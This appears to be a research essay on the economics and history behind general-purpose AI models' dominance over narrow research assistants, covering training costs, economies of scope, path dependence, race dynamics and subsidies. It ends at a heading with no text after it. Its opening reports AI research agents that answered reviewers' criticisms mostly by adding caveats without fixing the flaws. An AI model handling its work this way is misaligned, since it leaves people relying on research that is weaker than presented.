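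The human experts rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed technical faults and run hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was poor. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal would. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

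When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it made nearly all the same mistakes. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the same broad knowledge in both studies. It did well when a benchmark measured whether an idea had worked, but badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Broad training had not given it good enough judgement for the open-ended questions. This weakens the argument that narrow systems fail at research because they lack breadth, although a narrow system might have done even worse.

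Opus 4.8's success on the ten alignment problems shows that its abilities were sufficient, but not which of them it needed, so it doesn't show that breadth was necessary. Similarly, moving a chair across town in a removal lorry doesn't show that a small van would have been too small.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So the work doesn't require the strongest model, but it may still require a broad one, because Sonnet 5 is also a general-purpose model. To find out, someone would have to repeat the work with a model that understood machine learning and ordinary conversation but knew almost nothing about law, medicine or history.

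## Would anyone profit from a narrow research AI that worked?

A model that knew machine learning but almost no law or medicine might be a good alignment researcher, but companies could still have no reason to build it. Training costs the same whether the model has 100 users or 100 million, so a developer has to compare that cost with what all the users together would pay. There are probably too few alignment researchers to pay for an expensive model. Drug companies might be able to pay for one, but a developer would usually earn more by adapting a general-purpose model.

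### What alignment researchers could pay for

Developers bear most of the cost of a large model before it has any customers. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists computing power, data and staff as the main costs, and cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Computing power alone now costs about $500 million for a leading model.

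If 1,000 alignment researchers each paid $20,000 a year for a narrow assistant, the developer would receive $20 million a year. The real number of customers may be smaller. A 2025 estimate found the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety, a slightly wider field, and they would bring in $12 million a year at the same price. Another 500 or so worked on non-technical questions, but few of them would need an assistant that runs experiments.

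The developer can't spend all of this on training, because it also has to run the model, and newer models will soon make it out of date. If running costs take half the revenue and the model sells for two years, the sum is:

affordable training cost = researchers × (price − running cost) × years on sale

For technical AI safety, this gives 600 × ($20,000 − $10,000) × 2, or $12 million. The table applies the same assumptions to other numbers of customers. The figure for drug discovery is only an illustration.

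| Field | Paying researchers | Affordable training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, 2025 estimate | 600 | $12 million |
| Alignment, round number | 1,000 | $20 million |
| All AI safety, 2025 estimate | 1,100 | $22 million |
| Drug discovery, illustrative | 100,000 | $2 billion |

The developer would need 5,000 paying researchers to recover $100 million and 25,000 to recover $500 million. The field of technical AI safety grew from about 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025. If it kept doubling every three years, it would take another 16 years to reach 25,000.

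The assumed price could be too low. An assistant that did the work of a colleague might be worth $200,000 a year. Charging that much would raise the affordable training cost to $120 million if running costs still took half the revenue. But researchers would not pay that much if a general assistant did the same work for less.

A narrow assistant might also need much less training than GPT-4. The computing power to train BioMedLM, the small biomedical model, cost about $38,000, so $12 million would cover the computing for more than 300 such models. Nobody knows whether a good alignment assistant would cost $10 million or $1 billion. The small number of customers is a serious obstacle only if the assistant would cost well over $10 million.

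Running costs complicate the calculation. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek could treat the cost of a single answer as low. Research agents now work for days at a time, and Kirgis and colleagues budgeted $3,000 to run the model in their six-day test. At that rate, a researcher would spend more than $180,000 over a full year. If 600 researchers spent that much, a narrow model that halved their bills would save them about $55 million a year. That could pay for a lot of training, but a small general model might save them just as much.

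### One model for many fields

A general-purpose model spreads its training cost over far more people than a narrow research model does. If 600 researchers had to cover $500 million over two years, each would pay about $417,000 a year. With 100 million users, each would pay $2.50 a year.

Economies of scope are savings from making one product for many uses instead of a separate product for each. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a language model that can both plan a holiday and look for errors in code. Data can be the main expense in adapting such a model to a new field, since people often have to label it, but the customer usually has the data already. A healthcare provider, for example, can fine-tune a model on its own treatment records.

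Suppose a narrow model costs $100 million per field, while a general one costs $500 million plus $5 million for each field it is adapted to. For five fields, the narrow models are cheaper, at $500 million against $525 million. For ten, they cost $1 billion and the general model costs $550 million. A developer with customers in many fields will therefore choose the general model, even though each narrow model would have been a good investment by itself.

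Specialising a general model is also much easier than broadening a narrow one. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The count shows how easy derivatives are to make, though not how many are any good. A company that wanted to turn a chemistry model into a legal assistant would have to pay for much of the broad training it had skipped. Shilov and colleagues found that restoring even one subject, biology, can be laborious.

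This matters most when a developer doesn't know which field will pay. Suppose one of five fields will turn out to be worth $1 billion and the others nothing, and each is equally likely to be the valuable one. A narrow model for one field costs $150 million. It has a 20% chance of being in the right field and an 80% chance of losing the whole investment, so its expected profit is $50 million. A general model costs $500 million, but its developer can wait to see which field pays and then spend $5 million adapting the model, for a certain profit of $495 million.

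### Where should narrow assistants appear first?

If incentives explain why there are no narrow assistants, the first ones should appear in fields with many researchers who can pay. A developer could recover $500 million from a quarter of the 100,000 drug-discovery researchers in the table. That field would also gain the most from a model that was cheaper to run. If a narrow model costs $100 million to train and saves each user $2,000 a year, the savings from 25,000 users would cover the training cost in two years.

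Finance is a rich field, and it did attract a specialised model. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained mainly on Bloomberg's own collection of financial news, company filings and prices. It was more accurate than GPT-3 at financial tasks such as answering questions about bonds. Then GPT-4, a larger general model with more varied training data, did better than BloombergGPT even on specialised financial tasks.

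BloombergGPT fits the prediction that specialized models get built where there is money to be made, but a general model went on to outperform it, which suggests that lack of money was not the only obstacle. However, BloombergGPT was not a research assistant, and much of its training text was not financial. The general model also used much more computing power, as in many of the scientific comparisons. An investor would still notice how quickly BloombergGPT lost its advantage.

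OpenAI evidently thought the life sciences, which include drug discovery, were worth a product of their own, but it made that product, GPT-Rosalind, by adapting a general model. Economies of scope would lead one to expect this, because a field must be much larger to justify the cost of a separate model than to justify the cost of adapting a general one.

The prediction therefore holds only if a narrow assistant would earn more than its training cost and also be more profitable than an adapted general model. Suppose 100,000 scientists already pay a company $15,000 a year each for a general model adapted to drug discovery. If the company replaced it with a narrow model that was no better, the scientists would pay no more, and the company would have spent the training money for nothing. If the narrow model were so good that they would pay $20,000 each, the company would receive an extra $500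 million a year. A new company has no existing sales to lose, but it would have to win those scientists away from the general model.

Market size alone thus does not easily explain why there is no narrow assistant for drug discovery. The absence is easier to explain if narrow assistants, however good at research, would offer customers little or no advantage over general ones.

### Benefits that buyers don't pay for

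Alignment research is largely a public good, which means people benefit from it whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. If a researcher publishes a way to stop models from deceiving their users, every developer can adopt it, and the public is safer without having paid anything. An assistant that led to research worth $1 billion to society might still earn its developer only $12 million a year. The amount researchers are willing to pay for the assistant is therefore a poor measure of its value to society.

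But this applies just as much to a general assistant, so it explains why companies might spend too little on alignment tools of any kind, not why the existing tools are general.

The lack of dangerous abilities is a separate benefit, and it is specific to narrow systems. Suppose a laboratory can choose between a general assistant for $15,000 a year and an equally useful narrow one for $16,000. Because the narrow one can't write malware, it reduces the expected harm to other people by $5,000 a year. Choosing it would leave society $4,000 a year better off overall but the laboratory $1,000 worse off. The laboratory will therefore choose the general one unless it cares about strangers' safety or a rule makes it pay for the risk.

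Companies do bear some of the cost of unsafe products. Vipra and Korinek suggest that a developer with few competitors may give more weight to accidents and misuse, since competition encourages companies to release products quickly and spend less on safety research. They also warn that if much of the economy relies on the same model, a single flaw could cause damage in many places at once. Even a developer with no competitors would pay for only part of that damage.

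AI companies also need alignment research for their own models, and this demand doesn't show up in subscription revenue. A company might spend $100 million on an assistant that made its next model safe to sell. But its researchers already have the company's latest general model, often before customers do. A separate narrow assistant would have to improve on that model enough to justify a second training run.

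### The economy of specialised services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler predicted that advanced AI would consist of many services, each doing a limited kind of task. Some of these services would develop new ones. The collection as a whole would be generally intelligent, without any single system needing every ability.

Drexler based this partly on human organisations. Different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering at the same time because many specialised subjects have "little mutual dependence". He thought the same reasoning would apply to machines. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge.

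In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (January 2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many AI services needed similar faculties, combining them in one system would probably be more efficient. A system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would also save developers from training a new one for each task. Ngo still thought AI services would likely replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything.

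More than four years later, a critic of the forecast argued that it had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt. Training a separate model for each task could make sense in 2018, when budgets were small, but is wasteful when adequate performance takes 10²⁵ FLOP. In the critic's illustration, creating general intelligence costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, so the first task costs $1 trillion and the second only a thousandth as much. Automation would then spread to many fields almost at once, instead of starting with the most profitable and reaching the others over decades.

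This criticism is largely right about how developers now build AI, but it is a little unfair to Drexler. He acknowledged that building many differentiated systems might be expensive and suggested that developers could fine-tune an existing system for a similar task. He also didn't require every service to be narrow in capability. A translation service, for example, could draw on wide knowledge of the world and still only translate.

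By that standard, the economy of services already partly exists. Companies sell separate products for coding, customer service and biology, and many run on the same few general models. Defenders of the forecast point out that developers still specialise those models through fine-tuning and instructions, which can make them cheaper and more reliable. But demand for specialised services has not led to narrow research assistants, because companies have found that they can meet that demand with general models.

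### Specialists that share one model

A recent experiment seems to show specialists beating a generalist in a market. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The highest eligible bidder took the step, paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it, and kept any reward the step earned. An agent could therefore make money by leaving the task in a state that others would pay to continue from. The system removed agents that went into debt and made modified copies of the richest.

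One of the tests used questions about company finances. Each specialist could use only one of four tools, such as a search of company filings. Qi and colleagues then added a generalist that could use all four. It multiplied after about a dozen tasks but soon fell back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to roughly five to eight agents each. Qi and colleagues think the generalist did worse because its instructions had to cover too many different jobs.

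The specialists lasted because they were more useful to the group, not because they raised their bids. Each agent's bid is fixed when it enters, and a newcomer's bid is automatically set slightly above those of its first competitors so that it has at least one chance to act. After that, an agent survives only if its actions earn enough.

But all the agents ran on the same general-purpose language model, whose weights never changed. The specialists were that model given different instructions and tools, so none was narrow in capability. Creating a new specialist required only new instructions. The experiment therefore leaves out the cost of training a separate model, which is the main economic obstacle to a narrow assistant.

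The study by Qi and colleagues is good evidence that dividing work among agents can help. After 30 training tasks, the group of agents answered 60% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 45% for a single agent with every tool. The mathematics results are weaker evidence, because the group's best run scored 57.0%, ahead of the 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent, but its average run scored only 43.9%. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the agents' instructions may not be enough for tasks that require new skills.

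### What if the fields have little in common?

The main objection to the economic explanation is that economies of scope depend partly on a technical fact. One model can serve chemistry and law cheaply only if what it learns for one is useful for the other. If the two fields had nothing in common, training one model for both would cost as much as training a separate model for each.

Training one general model instead of many narrow ones saves more money when the fields share more skills. Suppose ten fields each need $100 million of training, of which $80 million teaches skills they all need, such as reading and reasoning. Ten separate models cost $1 billion. A single model learns the shared skills once, so it costs $80 million plus ten times $20 million, or $280 million. If only $10 million of each field's training is shared, the single model costs $910 million, a saving of 9%.

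Some economies of scope don't depend on shared skills. Vipra and Korinek use the term both for one model with many uses and for one company that makes several models. A company can use the same engineers, data centres and sales staff for ten narrow models, even if the models have nothing in common. These savings help explain why a few companies dominate AI, but they don't give those companies a reason to prefer general models.

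The economic explanation therefore depends on some of the same evidence as the technical one. If fields share most of their skills, general models have a large cost advantage, but a narrow model also has to learn many skills that are useful elsewhere. The dominance of general models alone doesn't show which of these facts matters more.

The two explanations still differ. In the example with $80 million of shared training, a chemistry model costs $100 million to build by itself, and it works. The only reason no one builds it is that a developer with the general model can add chemistry for $20 million. If a narrow assistant were infeasible, the $100 million would not buy a working model.

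A developer can also avoid paying for the shared skills by starting from a general model that someone else has released. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen models, so a company could take one and try to remove everything that alignment research doesn't need. Pruning or distilling a model of moderate size might well cost less than the $12 million that 600 researchers could support. High training costs can't explain why nobody sells an assistant made this way. Either removing the other abilities makes the model worse at research, or too few customers would pay to have them removed.

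## Could early choices or rivalry have locked in general models?

If training costs don't explain why nobody sells a narrow research assistant, early choices might. Engineers and investors have focused on general-purpose models, and software has been built around them. A narrow design that would have been just as good with the same attention may now be too far behind to catch up. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that today's technology depends on early choices that have since become hard to reverse. Alternatively, developers might all be willing to accept a world of narrow systems, but unable to stop building general ones without falling behind rivals that continue.

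### How an early lead can become permanent

The economist Brian Arthur published the best-known model of path dependence in 1989. In it, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. But each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because its makers gain experience and other companies produce parts and software for it.

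Suppose people choose between two technologies, A and B. At the start, each person's favourite is worth 10 units to them and the other is worth 8. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they chose. At first, people follow their own preferences. But if 30 people happen to have chosen A and only 9 have chosen B, the next person who prefers B gets 10.9 from B and 11 from A, and so chooses A. Everyone afterwards also chooses A, because its lead can only grow. This happens once either technology leads by more than 20 adopters, since a lead of 20 adds 2 units (20 × 0.1), which exactly offsets a person's preference for the other technology.

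Until one technology leads by 21 adopters, the lead goes up or down by one with each adopter, like a count of heads minus tails in a series of coin flips. One technology eventually gets that far ahead, after an average of 441 adopters, and chance alone determines which one because neither is better.

The winner can also be the worse option. Suppose each adopter of B adds 0.2 to its value instead of 0.1. If 41 people have chosen A and 10 have chosen B, the next person who prefers B gets 12.1 from A and 12 from B, so A wins. Yet with 1,000 adopters, B would have been worth nearly twice as much as A.

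The result depends on adopters caring only about present value and on nobody owning either technology. A company that owned B could pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later. Anyone who thinks general AI models won this way should explain why no investor has done something similar for narrow ones.

### Why most nuclear reactors use ordinary water

One of the standard historical cases of lock-in is nuclear power, which the economist Robin Cowan studied in a 1990 paper. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the fuel and slow neutrons. Other designs were also promising in the 1950s. Canada developed reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, while Britain and France cooled theirs with gas and slowed the neutrons with graphite.

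The United States Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, largely because they could be compact. Power stations don't need such compact reactors, but when the American government wanted a civilian plant quickly, the Navy's design was the furthest advanced. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a reactor from the naval programme. Light-water reactors also need enriched uranium, which the United States was already producing for weapons.

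In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices, often at a loss, and each new plant gave engineers more experience with the design. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in favour of light water in 1969. By then an electricity company had good reason to choose light water, even if another design would have been better had engineers built up as much experience with it. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) cites Cowan's case as one where early military demand locked in a design less suited to civilian use.

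The lock-in was never complete, since Canada kept its heavy-water reactors and exported some. An alternative can survive if a government keeps funding it.

### Was the winner really worse?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that many supposed cases of lock-in aren't real ones, because the winner was at least as good as its rival. The case they disputed most famously was the QWERTY keyboard, which Klinger and colleagues call a paradigmatic example of lock-in. In the usual story, the Dvorak layout was faster but couldn't replace QWERTY because typists had already learned QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis argued in 1990 that the main evidence for Dvorak came from a poorly controlled wartime Navy study, in which the layout's inventor was probably involved. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on Dvorak.

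They also pointed out that history can matter without doing harm, as when all drivers in a country keep to the left. An early choice may also turn out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen. In their view, a market has failed only if people passed over an alternative that they knew to be better and could have adopted at a worthwhile cost, and they found few convincing examples of this.

The same objection applies to the reactor case. Cowan reported that experts considered light water inferior, but nobody has spent as much on any other design, so nobody knows how good the others would have become. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades, had serious trouble with delays and costs, and eventually built a light-water plant too. This suggests that gas cooling was not clearly better, though Britain's programme was much smaller than the American one.

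Besides a lucky start, a case for lock-in needs evidence that an alternative would have been at least as good after similar investment, and that the leader stays ahead because switching is expensive. For AI, this means showing that narrow research assistants would have been about as good as general ones if developers had given them the same money and time.

### Chips that suited neural networks

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is an example. Klinger and colleagues explain that many of its key concepts date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s. This became possible partly because companies had developed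 powerful graphics processors for video games. Once deep learning worked, it attracted investment, which paid for more data and more computers suited to it.

The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, fits these processors especially well because it mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove any alternative was better. Still, hardware affected which ideas became cheap and convenient enough for many researchers to develop.

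Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe how hard it has become to switch to a different approach. Researchers have spent years building software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch and learning how to make neural networks perform well. Someone who tries an alternative has to work without most of that software and experience, and is less likely to gain recognition for the result. Each year of work on the leading approach makes further work on it easier, so exploring anything else looks less promising.

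Their best evidence comes from image recognition, where transformers replaced an older design, the convolutional network. When researchers gave a convolutional network some of the engineering improvements that had come with transformers, it became competitive with them on large collections of images, so part of the transformer's apparent advantage had come from improvements that the older design could also use. Liebowitz and Margolis ask for this kind of evidence, but it shows only that the convolutional network was about as good as the transformer.

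The hardware lottery is evidence about the design of a network, not about how many subjects the network covers. The same design can be used for narrow or general models. As Fishman and Hancox-Li note, AlphaFold is itself a transformer, trained on one prediction problem. The hardware lottery therefore explains why a chemistry assistant would probably be a transformer, but not why nobody has built one.

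People also debate whether neural networks dominate AI because they are naturally better or because they have received more investment, but this is a separate question from whether AI has to be general. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that automated science will need neural networks combined with logic, probability and other methods. "A purely neural system cannot guarantee logical validity, calibrated uncertainty or faithful provenance," he writes. King led the work on Adam, a narrow robot scientist that used logic. He also thinks that a system working on a scientific problem mainly needs to understand the immediate scientific context and does not need comprehensive knowledge of everything else.

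King's history includes expert systems, which are narrow programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. They dominated AI in the 1980s but lost out because collecting the rules was slow and expensive, and specialists often couldn't explain how they reached their judgements. King believes language models can now solve this problem by translating scientific papers into formal statements that other software can check. If he is right, general models will make this old kind of narrow system cheaper to build, rather than lock it out.

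### Did AI research become less diverse?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research was narrowing. They downloaded 1.84 million preprints published up to August 2020 and picked out the ones about AI. Software sorted the language of these papers' abstracts into 750 topics, and the researchers removed 193, mostly because they were too generic to be useful. They measured diversity by how evenly the research was spread over the topics, by how different the topics were from one another, and by a combination of the two.

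Evenness and the combined measure rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The measure of how different the topics were grew earlier and more smoothly. The researchers repeated the analysis with another definition of AI, another way of finding topics and an equal number of papers from each year. The results were broadly similar, though some versions showed a decline. So AI research mostly stopped becoming more diverse, which is a milder result than the narrowing in the paper's title.

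They also compared samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, with and without company involvement. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. A comparison of 188 organisations, adjusted for how much each had published, gave less clear results. Only 5 of its 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations were easy to distinguish from chance. The least diverse organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford and Berkeley.

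This is reasonable evidence that deep learning had gained momentum and that leading universities also worked on a limited range of topics. We can learn little from it about general-purpose models, because a laboratory that trains 50 specialised models and one that uses a single model for 50 subjects could have equally diverse topics. Companies specialised in topics such as product recommendations and advertising, for which they often used narrow systems. The data also ends more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

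### What could a narrow model reuse?

A developer who switched from general to narrow models would not have to start again, because much of what the industry has built would be just as useful for a narrow model.

| What the industry has built | Could a narrow model reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | yes |
| Training software and network designs | yes |
| Engineers' skills | mostly, with help from specialists in the field |
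| Data pipelines | the software, but only some of the data |
| Benchmarks | tests in its own field, but not broad rankings |
| Published general models | as a teacher or a starting point |
| Users' habits and connected software | partly |

Arthur's model shows why this matters. Let A be general models and B narrow ones. Suppose each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the kind they choose and 0.08 to the other, because both benefit from better chips and software. Each adopter in the lead is then worth a net advantage of only 0.02, and the tipping point is:

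lead needed = 2 / (0.1 − 0.08) = 100 adopters

Without the shared benefits, the tipping point was 20. If both technologies benefited equally from every adopter, no lead would be large enough to cause lock-in. The numbers are only illustrative, and general models' real lead could be far past the tipping point. But an industry that shares most of its equipment and methods is harder to lock in than one where each design needs its own.

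Benchmarks are among the hardest things to reuse. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which benchmarks and particular types of models reinforce each other, and mentions criticism of the field's preference for benchmarks that are supposed to indicate general ability. A chemistry assistant would do badly in a ranking that averages chemistry, law and programming, so its developers might struggle to attract investors and staff. Still, chemists could judge it on chemistry alone, and building a new chemistry benchmark would cost far less than building a leading model.

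AI agents increasingly write and test software, and Schieferdecker (2026) argues in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* that this is creating new path dependencies. Agents could strengthen the lock-in, since they presumably work best with popular tools, which appear most often in their training data. They could also weaken it by making it much easier to write the missing software for a neglected design.

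Narrow AI had the head start, which is the biggest problem for the lock-in explanation. The expert systems of the 1980s were narrow, and in the mid-2010s companies generally used separate models for translation, speech and images. If an early lead were decisive, general models should have struggled to replace them. Narrow research assistants never had such a lead, so general models could still have shut them out after becoming dominant. But general models must first have become dominant for some other reason, such as being more useful or serving many markets at once.

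### Two developers in a race

Rivalry could also keep developers on general models even if they would all prefer something else. Suppose two companies must each choose between building general and narrow systems. The table shows each company's payoff under two sets of assumptions. The payoff combines profit with how much the company values safety, and a higher number is better.

| Company 1 builds | Company 2 builds | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
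|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | narrow | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| narrow | general | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| general | narrow | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| general | general | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better with general systems whatever the other does. If its rival builds narrow systems, it gets 4 points instead of 3, and if its rival builds general ones, it gets 2 instead of 1. Both therefore build general systems and get 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both built narrow ones. Promising to build narrow systems doesn't help, because each company would gain by breaking the promise. One solution is to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 1 point for building general systems.

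Repeated dealings can also help. Suppose two companies agree to build narrow systems, and each will switch permanently to general ones if the other breaks the agreement. A company that breaks it gains 1 point in that round but loses 1 point in every later round. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the company values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if each company can quickly tell what the other is doing, but developers can train a model for months without announcing it.

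In the assurance game, a company prefers to build narrow systems if it expects the other to do the same. It builds general ones only because it fears being left behind. Let p be the probability that its rival will build narrow systems. The expected payoffs are:

narrow: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

general: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Narrow systems are therefore the better choice if p is above 50%. A company needs good evidence that its rival will build them too, but no penalty is necessary. Such evidence is harder to get when there are more rivals. If a company has five rivals, each independently 85% likely to build narrow systems, the chance that all five will do so is only 44%.

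Public statements can't easily show which game developers are in. In both games, developers would rather all build narrow systems than all build general ones, so an executive in either could sincerely regret the race. The games differ in whether a company would stop building general systems if it were sure that its rivals had stopped.

Both games also assume that general systems give a company some advantage over its rivals. If narrow assistants sold better, the same rivalry would push companies towards them. Klinger and colleagues discuss a 2017 model by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus in which companies race towards research with the quickest returns and neglect work with larger long-term benefits. The model might apply to narrow AI, but only if narrow AI would bring larger benefits that take longer to arrive.

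The games also assume that each company builds only one kind of system. A real company can sell a general model and also build a narrow assistant, though it has to spare staff and chips for it. Rivalry therefore better explains why companies keep general models than why nobody has built a narrow assistant. Universities and foundations aren't part of this rivalry, and they haven't built one either.

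### What Hassabis would have preferred

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and "done more things ...", perhaps curing cancer. In a 2026 interview, Cleo Abram reads this remark to him and says he made it to The Guardian the year before (transcript in Versolexis, *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*). The Guardian interview had appeared by August 5, 2025, when Crouse (2025) reported on it in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*. Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* puts the remark next to quotations from the Abram interview, which might suggest it came from there.

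Hassabis told Abram that, ideally, the best scientists would have worked together on general intelligence, as physicists do at the European laboratory CERN, and taken perhaps a decade or two longer. In the meantime, they could have used the same general algorithms to build many narrow systems for problems in medicine, energy and materials. Instead, ChatGPT became unexpectedly popular, and developers entered what he called a "ferocious" commercial race. He said rivalry between countries, such as the United States and China, added to the pressure to move fast.

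His account deserves some weight, because he knows what DeepMind was able to build and what it had to set aside. He was also criticising a race in which his own company is a leader. But he was speaking in hindsight, and the story suits someone who wants people to see him as a scientist first. He told Abram that the race had benefits too, such as faster progress and the chance for millions of people to find flaws in the systems.

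The remark is better evidence about research tools than about research assistants, since Hassabis wanted more systems like AlphaFold. He didn't say that DeepMind had planned a narrow assistant, or that one would have worked. He also said that language turned out to be much easier for AI than even optimists had expected, which would have made general models attractive even without a race. He added that the other leading laboratories were already experimenting with similar models, so without ChatGPT the change might still have come, but later.

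Dubach goes further and argues that chatbots took talent away from scientific AI. He estimates that AlphaFold 2 cost less than $1 million to train, and concludes that the field was short of people, not money. He points out that 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in the private sector in 2023, compared with roughly 20% two decades earlier. Companies clearly attract many researchers, but this shift took two decades, so a race that began with ChatGPT in late 2022 can hardly be the main cause.

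Low training costs also make rivalry a weaker explanation. If a useful narrow system costs $1 million to train, a university can build one whatever the leading companies do, and scientists outside those companies have built many specialised tools. Rivalry could explain the lack of narrow assistants only if an assistant needed so much more money, computing power or talent than a tool that only companies in the race could build one.

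## What could subsidies and rules change?

If a narrow assistant costs more than a university can afford, and the companies that could afford it prefer general models, somebody else has to change the incentives. A government or foundation can pay developers in advance or for results. A government can also make general models more expensive to build and sell.

Suppose a narrow assistant would cost $100 million to build and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it will earn $60 million more than it costs to run. The developer's expected profit is:

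expected profit = chance of success × (earnings + reward) + grant − cost

Without help, the developer expects to lose $70 million. It would expect to break even with a $70 million grant, or with a $140 million reward that the funder pays only if the assistant works. The funder expects to spend $70 million with either one.

The choice between grants and rewards matters more if developers are pessimistic. A developer who thought the chance of success was 10% would need a grant of $94 million or a reward of $940 million. A funder who put the chance at 50% would expect that reward to cost $470 million, so the grant would be much cheaper. Rewards make more sense when developers know their chances better than the funder does, because only those who expect to succeed will take part.

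Breaking even may not be enough, either. If the same engineers and chips could earn a $50 million profit on a general model, the grant in the first example would have to be $120 million. Rules that make general models less profitable reduce the grant needed.

| Lever | What it changes for the developer | Who bears most of the loss if the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or free public computing | lowers the cost of building | the funder |
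| Prize | raises the earnings from success | the developer |
| Advance purchase commitment | raises the earnings from each sale | the developer |
| Duties or liability for general models | lowers the profit from the alternative | the developer |

A non-profit laboratory doesn't have to choose the most profitable project, so it can ignore the $50 million. But it still has to compete with companies for staff and raise the money to train its models.

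### Drugs for rare diseases

The best-known example of a subsidy for unprofitable products is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983. It gave companies a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials (a quarter since 2018). It also offered research grants and seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same rare disease.

In the decade before the Act, companies brought fewer than 10 drugs for rare diseases to the American market. By the end of 2022, regulators had approved 882 uses of drugs that qualified for the Act's benefits, for 392 diseases. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a number of drugs and the second a number of uses. The biotechnology industry was also growing rapidly, so the Act doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, the increase is so large that many of these drugs were probably feasible before the Act but unprofitable.

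Some of the drugs already existed. Pimozide, a treatment for Tourette's syndrome, was on sale in Canada, but the company that could have sold it in the United States had stopped developing it because there were too few patients. American regulators approved it in 1984. A company in that position needed only a reason to finish development, but nobody is known to have set aside a finished or nearly finished narrow research assistant.

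A better comparison might be with the diseases the Act has not helped. About 94% of the roughly 7,000 known rare diseases still have no drug approved under it. Some are too rare to attract a company even with the subsidy, but for many of the others, nobody knows what treatment would work. If narrow assistants pose the same problem, better incentives would produce attempts but not necessarily a product.

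The Act's main reward, seven years without a direct competitor, would also be hard to copy. It is valuable to a drug company, but it wouldn't protect a narrow chemistry assistant from general models that chemists could use instead.

### A promise to buy vaccines

An advance purchase commitment is a promise, often made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets certain standards. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. The vaccines were for poor countries, which could not pay enough to make it worthwhile for manufacturers to build extra factories.

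Companies that joined had to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. In return, they received an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of their doses. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, for example, could earn $225 million in extra payments. GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, and an Indian manufacturer joined later with a third vaccine. In a 2020 review, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

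The vaccine scheme paid only for doses that countries wanted, so a company could not collect the money for a vaccine nobody used. A similar scheme for AI could pay part of the price each time a laboratory chose an approved narrow assistant. Unlike a prize, these payments would help keep the assistant in use.

But pneumococcal vaccines were an easy target, because an earlier one had been on sale in the United States since 2000 and both companies had new versions in late development when the donors made their promise. The scheme is therefore good evidence that a guaranteed market leads companies to build factories, but poor evidence that it leads them to invent a new kind of product. A commitment to buy narrow assistants would require companies to take a much larger technical risk.

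### LawZero: a safer design, but not a narrow one

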